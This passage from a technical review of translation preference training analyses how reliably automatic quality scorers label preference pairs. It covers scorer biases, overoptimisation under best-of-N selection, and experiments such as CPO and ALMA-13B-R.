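Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected translation under the model in training. The weight is $w = \min(e^{1.5z} - 1,\ 1)$, where $z$ is the absolute difference between the two translations' average log-probabilities per token. At $z = 0$, the rejected translation has no effect. Once $z$ reaches about 0.46, $w$ is 1 and the loss is the same as CPO's.

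This measures similarity by probability rather than wording, so it also weakens some useful corrections. Suppose two 15-token translations of the ferry sentence differ only in the time, and the model gives "six" a probability of 0.9 and "seven" 0.05. Then $z$ is about 0.19 and $w$ about 0.33, so the correction gets about a third of the usual weight, although a wrong time is a major error.

Xu, Murray and colleagues compared the losses on translation from English into Estonian, Finnish, Japanese, Georgian, Korean and Chinese. They did not use a scorer to rank their pairs. The rejected translation was the model's own output, and the chosen one was either the human reference or GPT-4o's revision of that output. SFT alone scored 26.5 on BLEU and 90.1 on COMET. CPO lowered BLEU to 22.2 but left COMET almost unchanged at 90.2, so the wording had moved away from the references even though the meaning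 seemed intact. Adaptive rejection, their name for the weighted loss, scored 27.8 and 90.6. Plain DPO scored only 53.6 on COMET. Every method with a $\beta$ used the same value, which may have been a bad choice for some methods, but the drop in BLEU under CPO is consistent with over-rejection.

### How often the scorer is right

The label is the other possible source of error. Suppose the true quality and the scores of a model's candidates for one source are jointly normal with correlation $r$, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate with score $s$ then has an expected quality of $rs$, and its actual quality varies around this with a variance of $1 - r^2$. The examples here use $r = 0.34$, which Agrawal and colleagues measured for their best scorer on English-to-German translation.

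Take two candidates at random. The difference in their quality, $D_Q$, and the difference in their scores, $D_S$, also have correlation $r$, so

$$D_S = r\,D_Q + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,E$$

where $E$ is independent of $D_Q$ and has the same variance. If we plot the pair as a point with coordinates $D_Q$ and $E$, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. $D_Q$ changes sign across one line through the origin and $D_S$ across another, and the angle between the lines is $\arccos r$. The scorer gets the order wrong if the point lies in either of the two wedges where the signs disagree. Together the wedges take up $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the circle, so the chance of a correct label is

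$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.34$ this gives 61%, not much better than tossing a coin.

Developers rarely label random pairs, though. If they choose the top-scoring of $N$ candidates, that translation's expected score is $m_N$, the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal variables, and its expected quality is $r\,m_N$. For 50 candidates, $m_N$ is 2.25, so the chosen translation is on average 0.76 standard deviations better than a typical sample, compared with 2.25 for a perfect scorer. About one in five of the imperfect scorer's choices would still be worse than the model's average translation.

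Pairing the best candidate with the worst gives more accurate labels, because a large gap in scores is harder to get by luck. With a gap of $G$, the label is correct with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{rG}{\sqrt{2(1 - r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Averaging over the gaps that $N$ candidates produce gives the last column below.

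| Candidates | Gain in quality, perfect scorer | Gain in quality, $r = 0.34$ | Correct labels, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 66% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.43 | 74% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.52 | 78% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.76 | 87% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.85 | 90% |

The same formula supports minimum-gap rules, since it predicts 60% correct labels at a gap of one standard deviation and 78% at a gap of three. It also suggests not pairing every candidate with the one ranked just below it, because with 50 candidates only about 51% of those pairs would have the right label.

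### Noise and bias

Wrong labels do less damage if they are independent of each other. Suppose 1,000 random pairs all concern the same habit, such as leaving out part of the source, and the scorer labels 61% of them correctly. Right labels then outnumber wrong ones by about 220, while chance typically shifts that margin by only about 30, so the model gets a clear signal even though the scorer is often wrong. But a rare word may matter in only five pairs, and then there is a 30% chance that most of the five labels are wrong.

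A scorer's bias pushes the choice in the same direction in every pair. Suppose that length is unrelated to quality among the candidates, but the scorer's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with shortness (an invented figure). The top-scoring of 50 candidates will then be 0.67 standard deviations shorter than average. In pairs of the best- and worst-scoring candidates, the chosen translation is truly better 87% of the time and shorter 84% of the time. Because these rates are so close, the pairs train the model to write shorter translations about as much as they train it to write better ones. Adding more pairs makes both patterns clearer, so it doesn't correct the bias.

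Most scorers give the same text the same score every time, so their errors are not random. The calculation treats as noise the part of the error that follows no pattern the translation model can learn. A larger model, or one trained on more pairs, may learn patterns in it that nobody has noticed.

Averaging scorers can't remove a bias they share. *Tower+* (2025), a report on a family of multilingual models, notes that reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 tended to overrate Gemma 2's own outputs, and some of the candidates came from Gemma models. Several scorers could easily share such a bias. Developers can test for a bias they suspect, for example by comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected translations, but this won't find one they haven't thought of.

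### Selecting too hard

Picking the best from a larger set of candidates moves the output further from what the model would normally produce. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $\pi$ and the original model $\pi_0$, it is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ over translations $y$ drawn from $\pi$ for a source text $x$.

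For best-of-$N$ selection there is a simple formula. Give each possible translation its percentile $u$ by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to have any percentile, while the best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence between them is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 2.9 for 50 candidates and 5.9 for 1,024, so twenty times as many candidates only doubles the distance.

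*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to produce the same text twice, and loose when a few outputs hold most of the probability. If a model has two equally probable outputs, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many samples one draws. A short sentence sampled at a low temperature may be close to that case. The bound applies only to selection, and training with DPO or CPO can move the model further from its starting point with every pass over the data.

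Beirami and colleagues also showed that the highest-scoring of $N$ samples will outscore a fresh one at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 98% for 50 candidates. Under the normal model with $r = 0.34$, the selected translation is truly better than a fresh sample only about 71% of the time, but a developer who evaluates with the same scorer would see a win rate of 98%.

Noise alone can't make quality fall, because $r\,m_N$ keeps growing with $N$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that quality did fall. They worked with general instructions, not translation, and used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected outputs with the small models and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence,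 a simple curve fitted best-of-$N$ selection:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, $d(a - b\log d)$.

Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores when the extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and more training comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The main translation scorers were trained on far more data than that in total, but possibly on very little for some languages.

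DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found much the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses, and GPT-4 judged the results. With a low $\beta$, which allows more drift, the models often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The training loss was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries, so it was little help in detecting the decline. People had labelled those pairs, so a scorer's mistakes would add to this effect.

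Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the reward model's training data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the judge. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gains closely, even when a third of the labels were flipped, although plain $\log M$ did about as well for the smallest reward model.

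For translation, $M$ would be the number of human judgements used to train the scorer. Using that scorer to label another 100,000 pairs would not increase $M$. Collecting more human judgements would, but the achievable gain grows slowly with $M$. If the law carried over unchanged, going from a thousand judgements to a million would raise the gain by about 40%.

*NaturalFlow*, the speech system that must avoid long pauses, guards against over-optimisation by taking its chosen translations from the second fifth of the ranking and allowing the top fifth to be rejected. If scores and quality were jointly normal, this would be a mistake. With $r = 0.34$, the top fifth would average 0.48 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and the second fifth only 0.18. The rule makes sense only if the highest-ranked candidates are worse, as its designers believed.

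### Where translation data may differ

Using 0.34 as the scorer's correlation with true quality assumes that one linguist's ratings are exactly right. If those ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, and their errors are unrelated to the scorer's, the scorer's real correlation is 0.34/0.7, or about 0.49. The scorer would then rank 66% of random pairs correctly instead of 61%. But scorers learn from human ratings and may pick up the raters' biases. If the linguist and the scorer both overrate fluent text, 0.34 could be too high.

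A single correlation also hides differences between sources and between kinds of candidates. Agrawal and colleagues measured their correlation on the outputs of five systems. Samples from one model may be more alike and harder to rank. Their quality varies less, so a gain of 0.76 standard deviations may be a small improvement. If every sample mistranslates the same idiom, selection can't fix the error. MBR scores also don't fit the setup, because a candidate's score depends on which other candidates the model produced.

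Finally, translation quality isn't normally distributed. A normal distribution has no maximum, but a translation can't have fewer than zero errors. If a third of a model's samples are free of errors, ten samples will include at least one of these 98% of the time. Drawing 40 more would then barely improve a perfect scorer's choices, but would make an imperfect scorer more likely to choose a bad translation that it scores too highly.

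## Tests of the scorers against human judgement

The correlation of 0.34 in the previous section's calculations comes from a small annotation study that Agrawal and colleagues ran before building their dataset. They wanted to find out how often the translation a scorer ranks highest is also the one a person prefers when all the candidates are good. Later studies have used more annotators and newer scorers, and some have tested for particular scoring errors.

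### Picking the best of five good translations

Agrawal and colleagues took 200 sources from each of two WMT 2023 test sets, English to German and Chinese to English. They translated each source with Google Translate, GPT-4, two sizes of the open translation model TowerInstruct, and ALMA-13B-R, which Xu and colleagues had trained on pairs made with a scorer. One linguist per language pair read all five translations of a source together and rated each from 0 to 100, giving equal scores to translations that seemed equally good.

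The system averages for the German translations were between 83 and 88, with no significant differences. The averages for Chinese-to-English varied more, with Google Translate and GPT-4 at about 80 and the other three systems between 66 and 69.

Agrawal and colleagues then ran several versions of CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-23 on the same translations. Averaging the scores from two sizes of xCOMET worked best overall. The averaged scores had a Spearman rank correlation with the linguist's ratings of 0.33 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. The translation they ranked first was also the linguist's top choice, or tied for it, 47% and 49% of the time, respectively.

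Ties make the second figure look better than it is. The counts of top-rated translations imply that the English-to-German linguist had 1.3 favourites per source on average, so a random pick from five would succeed about 26% of the time. The Chinese-to-English linguist had almost two, which raises the chance level to about 39%. The scorer therefore beat chance by about 21 percentage points for English to German and 10 for Chinese to English. For Chinese to English, always picking Google Translate would have succeeded about 57% of the time, more often than any scorer in the study.

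The study is weaker evidence about which scorer is best. With 200 sources, each success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. For English to German, one size of CometKiwi tied with the xCOMET average, and COMET, which also uses the reference, had a higher success rate of 50.5%.

Only one linguist judged each language pair, so we can't tell a scorer's mistake from a linguist's personal taste, or know how often two linguists would choose the same favourite. The linguists gave equal scores to about 10% of the English-to-German translation pairs and 25% of the Chinese-to-English ones. Agrawal and colleagues' dataset always marks one translation as better, so it turns some of these ties into arbitrary preferences.

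### Tests with more annotators

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, had three annotators per language pair compare translations from six systems. The annotators judged 1,600 pairs of translations for English to Chinese and 1,600 for Russian to Chinese, marking the better translation in each pair or calling a tie. They agreed fairly well on overall quality, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 and 0.75 for the two language pairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how often each automatic judge matched the majority on pairs that the majority did not call a tie.

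| Judge | English to Chinese | Russian to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 55.7% | 58.0% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 61.4% | 61.2% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 61.6% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one overall question | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, three criteria | 65.3% | 70.1% |

Random guessing would get 50%, and the normal model in the previous section gave 61% for random pairs. xCOMET, the scorer Agrawal and colleagues chose, did worst of these scorers.

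The last row is for DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model from January 2025. It compared the translations on faithfulness, fluency and style in turn, and the translation that won on more criteria won overall. It did better than the learned scorers even though it could call a tie, which always counted as a mistake here. Language models don't always beat learned scorers. On pairs that Gao, Yang and colleagues derived from WMT's MQM scores, the reasoning model QwQ-32B got 72.4% for Japanese to Chinese, against 68.2% for the best learned scorer, but 66.3% for English to German, against 67.9% for xCOMET-XXL.

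Language models used as judges have their own biases. Across the seven models in the study, swapping the order of the two English-to-Chinese translations changed about a third of the judgements on individual criteria. A developer can have the judge compare each pair in both orders and drop the pairs where its answers are inconsistent. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 also favoured translations by earlier versions of themselves more than the annotators did. If candidates are pooled from several models, this bias would put too many translations by models related to the judge among the chosen ones. It should matter less when all the candidates come from the same model.

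WMT tested scorers on harder material in its 2025 shared task. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 scorers on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems in each. They chose sources that an automatic estimator rated as difficult, and many segments were whole paragraphs. For single segments, they measured how often a scorer and an annotator agreed on which of two translations of the same source was better, counting a tie as a third possible answer. For whole systems, they used a pairwise accuracy that also accounts for statistical confidence. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

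| Scorer | Uses a reference | Single segments | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| GEMBA-v2 (prompts GPT-4.1 mini) | no | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| MetricX-25, QE version | no | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| Control that sees only the translation | no | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.484 | 0.526 |
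| Claude 4 | no | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| Control that sees only the source | no | 0.193 | 0.509 |

The control in the last row sees only the source and gives all its translations the same score, so its 0.193 is the share of pairs that the annotators tied. Guessing at random without ever calling a tie would get about 0.40. If CometKiwi-22 called no ties, its 0.484 would mean that it ordered about 60% of the untied pairs correctly, which is close to the *FiRE* result for larger versions. Claude 4 was below the guessing level, probably because it gave many translations the same round score. Its low result is less serious for preference data than it looks, because the developer loses a tied pair but doesn't get a wrong label from it.

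CometKiwi-22 did worse than the control that never sees the source, so it could hardly have been checking whether these translations were accurate. The top two segment-level scorers, YiSi-1 and chrF, don't learn from human ratings. YiSi-1 uses a pretrained language model to compare the meaning of words in the translation and the reference. Lavie and colleagues called this result surprising and suggested that the difficult sources, long segments and wider range of languages may explain it. Metric interference may also have contributed, since some of the translation systems had been tuned on learned metrics. Annotators rated only the half of the sources whose translations differed most according to chrF, which may have given chrF some advantage.

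Scorers seem to agree with each other more than they agree with people. The labels in Feng and colleagues' benchmark for translation reward models come from the scorer CometKiwi. MT-Ranker-large, a model trained to compare two translations, matched those labels on 86% of pairs that begin with the same words and 78% of other pairs. In *FiRE*, it matched the human majority only 61% of the time. Part of this gap may come from easier pairs in the benchmark, since the texts and languages were different and Feng and colleagues had removed the closest calls from the pairs with a shared beginning. The rest may come from errors that the scorers share.

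For its 2026 round, WMT switched to contrastive ESA, the side-by-side protocol, and added a task to detect error-free segments. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry that prompts GPT-5.4 for a score without having it list errors first. They tried many prompts on earlier WMT data and kept only those that separated good from bad translations better than CometKiwi-22 and xCOMET-XL did. They counted a segment as error-free if annotators had marked no error in it and scored it at least 85. A developer could use such a detector to discard pairs whose chosen translation seems to contain errors, even if it was the best of those sampled.

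### Picking from a thousand samples

A scorer that misses the best candidate half the time may still avoid most of the bad ones. Tan and colleagues tested this with human annotators in a reranking experiment, in which CometKiwi-22 picked from 1,024 English-to-Japanese translations produced by the open language model Qwen2.5. The table gives the annotators' average ESA scores for all five sizes of the model.

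| Model size (parameters) | Single sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The selected translations were better for all five models, and those from the largest model scored 73.5, slightly higher than the human references. This fits the theory that even a weak scorer raises average quality if it has enough candidates to choose from.

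The gains may be smaller in practice, because the single samples were random draws at a temperature of 1 and a greedy translation would probably have been a stronger baseline. The test also used only 50 segments per model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter one on single samples, probably by chance, and the gains of 5 or 6 points for the two largest models could also be partly chance. Annotators didn't rate selections from smaller sets, so quality may have peaked before 1,024 candidates. BLEU and chrF++ both peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly.

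The result supports using the top-scoring candidate as the chosen translation in preference data, at least for languages that the model handles well. Icelandic was an exception. For one source about prison oversight, CometKiwi gave 0.30 to a single sample of mostly invented Icelandic words and 0.80 to the top-scoring of 1,024 samples, which was in Chinese apart from its first two letters. Pairing these two would train the model to answer in the wrong language. There was no good Icelandic candidate, so drawing more samples only made it more likely that one would be fluent text in another language.

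### Length

In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds of length bias in QE scorers. To test for the first, they scored professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages, starting with the opening segment of each document and adding one segment at a time, up to five. The added text was correct, so the scores should have stayed about the same, but all six scorers gave the five-segment passages lower scores on average in every language. On a scale from 0 to 100, where a minor MQM error takes off 4 points, the drop was 4 to 8 points for MetricX-24 and 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi.

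This bias mostly affects comparisons between translations of different sources. A fixed score threshold, such as the one in ReST, would discard too many long passages. Candidates for the same source are usually closer in length, so the penalty largely cancels within a pair.

The second test is closer to how developers build preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues had a language model reword translations of 200 to 500 tokens and looked for pairs of similar quality but different length. Two professional annotators checked every pair, leaving 1,759 that both considered equally good. An unbiased scorer should prefer the shorter translation half the time.

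| Scorer | Prefers shorter, from English | Prefers shorter, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

On average, the learned scorers tend to prefer shorter translations, the two small language models show little length bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to prefer longer translations. The bias varies widely between languages. CometKiwi preferred the shorter translation in 76% of Japanese-to-English pairs but only 42% of English-to-German pairs, although each figure comes from fewer than 100 pairs.

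A bias of this size can have a large effect on preference data. If scores and lengths are jointly normal, a scorer that prefers the shorter text in 60.4% of random pairs has a correlation of 0.32 between score and shortness. This is slightly higher than the correlation in the previous section's invented example, where 84% of the pairs favoured the shorter translation. The effect may be smaller for single sentences, whose translations can vary less in length. Averaging a learned scorer's scores with those of a judge like Gemini might cancel some of the bias, since the two have opposite length biases.

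Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX-24's penalty for long passages to its training data, where long translations without errors are rare. Larger versions of the model were no less biased towards shorter candidates. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version to predict errors per unit of length and multiplied its prediction by the length, the penalty for passages of more than three segments shrank, with little change in accuracy on WMT's standard tests. The retrained scorer might still favour the shorter of two candidates, because comparing two wordings of the same text is a different problem from scoring passages that grow by adding correct text.

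### Wrong names and wrong languages

Some developers score candidates against human references, as Li and colleagues did for document translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT's MQM annotations from 2022 to 2024 and found errors in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. In 2024, the human reference did not rank first in any of the three language pairs.

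To test how such mistakes affect scorers, Kim and colleagues corrupted the German, Chinese and Korean references for 705 English segments. They scored the same translation against the clean and the corrupted reference, and counted how often the corrupted one gave a higher score. Most corruptions rarely raised the score. The main exception was replacing the names of people, places or organisations with others of the same type, which raised it in 27% of segments for xCOMET-XXL, 23% for MetricX-24-XXL and 98% for chrF. When only a few names changed, the figures for xCOMET and MetricX rose to 38% and 30%.

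The chrF result looks suspicious. A correct translation should share fewer characters with a reference that contains the wrong name, yet its chrF score rose by 43 points on average. GPT-5.5, the language model that made the replacements, may also have changed other wording and brought the references closer to the translations. If so, the rates for the learned scorers are probably too high as well.

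Kim and colleagues also replaced references with translations into a different language. chrF always rated these worse than the references, but xCOMET rated them better in 12% of segments and MetricX in 14%. MetricX's penalty for a reference in the wrong language averaged 0.8 points on its 25-point scale, compared with 7.1 for an unrelated sentence in the right language. Both scorers build on multilingual models that represent similar meanings similarly in any language, which may also be why Chinese text can score well as an Icelandic translation.

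A wrong name in the reference may do little harm to a preference pair if every candidate has the right name, because the candidates' scores should all drop by about the same amount. The greater danger is that the scorer barely penalises a candidate with a wrong name. Kim and colleagues changed the references rather than the candidates, so their results make this plausible but don't measure it.

Kim and colleagues also tried combining each reference-based score with the score from a QE version of the same scorer. Averaging made no difference, because the QE score is the same whichever reference is used. Taking the lower of the two scores reduced xCOMET's rate for swapped names from 38% to 21%, but mostly by ignoring the reference. For preference pairs, where the candidates differ, averaging could still help if the QE scorer can identify the right name. Comparing the names in the source and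 the candidate directly would be more reliable, but requires a way to match spellings across scripts. Kim and colleagues suggest training scorers to make this comparison.

### Accuracy and fluency

One scorer may penalise a mistranslation heavily and another may care more about awkward wording. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, show that which of them looks better can depend on the translation systems in the test. They divided MQM errors into accuracy errors and fluency errors, and described each set of systems by

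$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the systems' accuracy and fluency scores. If the accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the fluency scores 1, $\beta$ is 0.8. The overall human ranking then mostly follows accuracy, and a scorer can do well in the test even if it judges fluency badly.

Shayegh and Kazemi varied $\beta$ by weighting some systems more than others, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. The ranking of several versions of MetricX and xCOMET changed with $\beta$ on WMT's 2023 Chinese-to-English data, but hardly changed on the 2024 English-to-German data.

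A scorer used to make preference data has to rank sampled candidates, which may vary in different ways from WMT's systems. Samples from a strong model may nearly all have the right meaning and differ mostly in fluency. Samples from a weaker model may differ more in accuracy, and a scorer that favours fluency would then produce mislabelled pairs like the one in the ferry example. In a possible case of this from *FiRE*, CometKiwi ranked ALMA-13B-R among the best of six systems, while DeepSeek-R1 rated it fairly fluent but second from last for faithfulness. Both judgements are automatic, however, so the disagreement doesn't show which is right.

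Shayegh and Kazemi recommend writing a few pairs in which one translation is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, and deciding which translation in each pair should win. Developers can then adjust $\beta$ until the test favours scorers that make the same choices. The same value of $\beta$ can have different effects on different datasets, so developers would need to repeat this for each dataset.

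### Gender and unfamiliar text

Lavie and colleagues report that specially designed test sets revealed systematic gender bias, among other weaknesses, in current scorers. Even a small bias could matter for a source such as "The doctor is late". A German translation needs a masculine or feminine noun for the doctor, but the English doesn't indicate which is right. If two candidates differ only in that choice, the scorer's bias alone determines the label, and DPO training then mostly changes the gendered words. A developer could remove pairs that differ only in gender when the source leaves it open, or include both versions as correct translations in SFT.

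Unfamiliar subjects and languages are a more general problem for scorers. Agrawal and colleagues warn that QE scorers can be sensitive to the type of text. They tested their scorers on WMT data in two language directions, then used the best one to rank translations of web text in 18 directions. WMT's 2025 test suggests that accuracy can drop a lot on new material. Systematic mistakes, such as high scores for Icelandic translations that contain Chinese text, would do the most harm.

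A small human test on the developer's own candidates would give some warning of an unreliable scorer. With 200 untied pairs, the standard error of the scorer's measured accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a scorer that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing. One person working at the pace of Agrawal and colleagues' linguists would take about four hours to rate those 400 translations.

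## Training experiments: do scorer-labelled pairs improve translation?

A scorer that ranks only about 60% of random pairs correctly could still improve a translation model, and several teams have tested this by training models on scorer-labelled pairs. Most evaluated the results with learned scorers, often ones closely related to those that labelled the data. Only a few asked people to judge the translations.

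### The CPO experiment

Much of the later work builds on the experiment in which Xu and colleagues introduced CPO. They started from ALMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 already fine-tuned for translation. Their data covered translation between English and Czech, German, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, in both directions. They made about 20,000 pairs by matching the best of three pooled candidates with the worst, then added about 2,000 human comparisons. They trained for one pass over the data, updating only 12 million added parameters, and called the resulting model ALMA-13B-R.

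The table gives averages over the five directions from English and the five into English, on WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022. The CometKiwi and xCOMET scores come from the same versions of those models that labelled the pairs.

| Model | From English: CometKiwi | xCOMET | BLEU | Into English: CometKiwi | xCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B | 82.66 | 92.76 | 31.87 | 81.50 | 86.74 | 35.82 |
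| + SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 30.90 | 81.99 | 88.40 | 36.53 |
| + DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 30.87 | 81.36 | 86.58 | 35.28 |
| + DPO with imitation term | 84.74 | 93.53 | – | 82.42 | 89.05 | – |
| + CPO (ALMA-13B-R) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 27.03 | 82.43 | 89.11 | 35.45 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 33.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 | 37.09 |
| Human references | 83.47 | 92.85 | – | 80.10 | 85.77 | – |

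ALMA-13B-R's translations from English scored higher on the two learned scorers than those of GPT-4, the human references and WMT's winning systems. Its translations into English came close to GPT-4's. On WMT's 2023 texts, it averaged 79.0 on CometKiwi over six directions, compared with 76.0 for ALMA-13B and 77.7 for the competition winners.

BLEU, however, falls by almost 5 points for translation from English. Xu and colleagues include a table that converts score differences into the chance that human judges would agree about which system is better. By that table, the CometKiwi gain from English implies a probability above 90% that people would prefer ALMA-13B-R, while the BLEU drop implies a probability above 85% that they would prefer the original model. Xu and colleagues trust the learned scorers, arguing that BLEU has become a poor guide to strong systems. But the conversion assumes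 that a scorer is as reliable for this model as for any other, which is doubtful because the model was trained on the scorer's choices.

### Better translations or better scores

Xu and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. First, they rebuilt the training data using only one of the scorers. For translation from English, pairs labelled by xCOMET alone raised the CometKiwi score to 85.43, and pairs labelled by CometKiwi alone raised it to 85.87. Training on the same scorer used for evaluation therefore added only 0.44 points to a gain of about 3. This shows that the model did not just learn the quirks of one scorer, although the two scorers probably share some. Second, they evaluated the model with BLEURT, which belongs to a different family of metrics. BLEURT scores also rose, from 75.0 to 76.0 for translation from English and from 74.0 to 74.8 for translation into English.

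Training with SFT or DPO on the same scorer-labelled data also slightly lowered the scores for translation from English. Xu and colleagues conclude that the scores are hard to raise without a real improvement, so CPO's gains are unlikely to come from metric bias.

The table above weakens this argument. When translating into English, SFT raised the scores and achieved about 70% of CPO's gain on xCOMET. DPO also raised them in both directions once it had an imitation term. Its original failure therefore seems to be a problem with the loss, and is weak evidence about how easily a model can exploit the scorers. SFT may have failed when translating from English simply because ALMA seems to have produced 31% to 46% of the chosen translations itself, depending on the language, and a model learns little from imitating its own output. In those pairs, most of the new information is in the rejected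 translation, which SFT doesn't use.

If one method can't raise a score, that doesn't show whether another method's higher score comes from better translations or from flaws in the scorer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with general instructions, the same optimisation produced real gains at first and false ones later.

The human evaluation is much better evidence. The original ALMA-13B and ALMA-13B-R each translated 400 Chinese sentences into English, and four bilingual speakers rated both translations of 100 sentences each on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which model produced which. The average rating was 4.86 for the original model and 5.16 for ALMA-13B-R. ALMA-13B-R won 37.5% of the comparisons, the original model won 22.2%, and the rest were ties. A lead that large over about 240 untied comparisons is very unlikely to be chance.

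BLEU had fallen by 2.2 points for Chinese to English, so Xu and colleagues were right to disregard it at least there. But that direction also had the largest CometKiwi gain of the five into English, 2.8 points against less than 1 for each of the others. Nobody rated translations from English, where the learned scorers and BLEU disagreed most. The speakers also did not compare CPO with SFT, so their ratings don't show whether the model needed the rejected translations.

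### ALMA-13B-R beside GPT-4

Ratings that linguists gave five systems for Agrawal and colleagues, including ALMA-13B-R and GPT-4, provide a separate check. On Xu and colleagues' Chinese-to-English test, the two systems had scored within half a point of each other on both CometKiwi and xCOMET. The linguist who rated Chinese-to-English gave GPT-4 an average of 79.1 out of 100 and ALMA-13B-R 66.0, the lowest of the five.

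The linguist's ratings are evidence against the claim that the models were equally good, but they don't show that preference training failed. The two TowerInstruct models, which had not had this training, did only slightly better. All three may have handled the test's many flawed source sentences worse than GPT-4 did. The linguist also didn't rate the original ALMA-13B, so the ratings don't contradict the improvement that the four bilingual speakers found.

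Automatic scores were partly right about the linguist's sentences. COMET scored GPT-4 above ALMA-13B-R, 79.9 to 79.3, but differences on COMET are usually small, so a reader could easily take this for a near tie. For English to German, xCOMET ranked ALMA-13B-R second of the five systems, ahead of GPT-4. The linguist ranked ALMA-13B-R fourth, but the human averages were too close to separate the systems reliably.

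The disagreement between metrics was larger on the full WMT 2023 test of translation from English. Of the systems that Agrawal and colleagues compared, which included GPT-4 and Google Translate, ALMA-13B-R had the best MetricX score and the worst chrF score (47.6, compared with 56.9 for GPT-4).

One reason may be length. When Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct-7B on Xu and colleagues' pairs, its chrF score for translation from English fell from 52.3 to 49.9, and its translations became significantly longer. They found that the chosen translations in those pairs were longer on average than the rejected ones, and that about 45% of the chosen translations came from GPT-4. A model trained on these pairs can learn GPT-4's tendencies as well as its accuracy, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much people like those tendencies.

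### Training on 18,000 pairs

Agrawal and colleagues' dataset, MT-Pref, has 18,000 pairs, about 1,000 for each of 18 translation directions. They used it to train TowerInstruct-7B with several losses and tested the resulting models on WMT's 2023 texts in six directions. The agreement column shows how often a model assigned a higher probability to the translation a linguist rated best than to the one rated worst.

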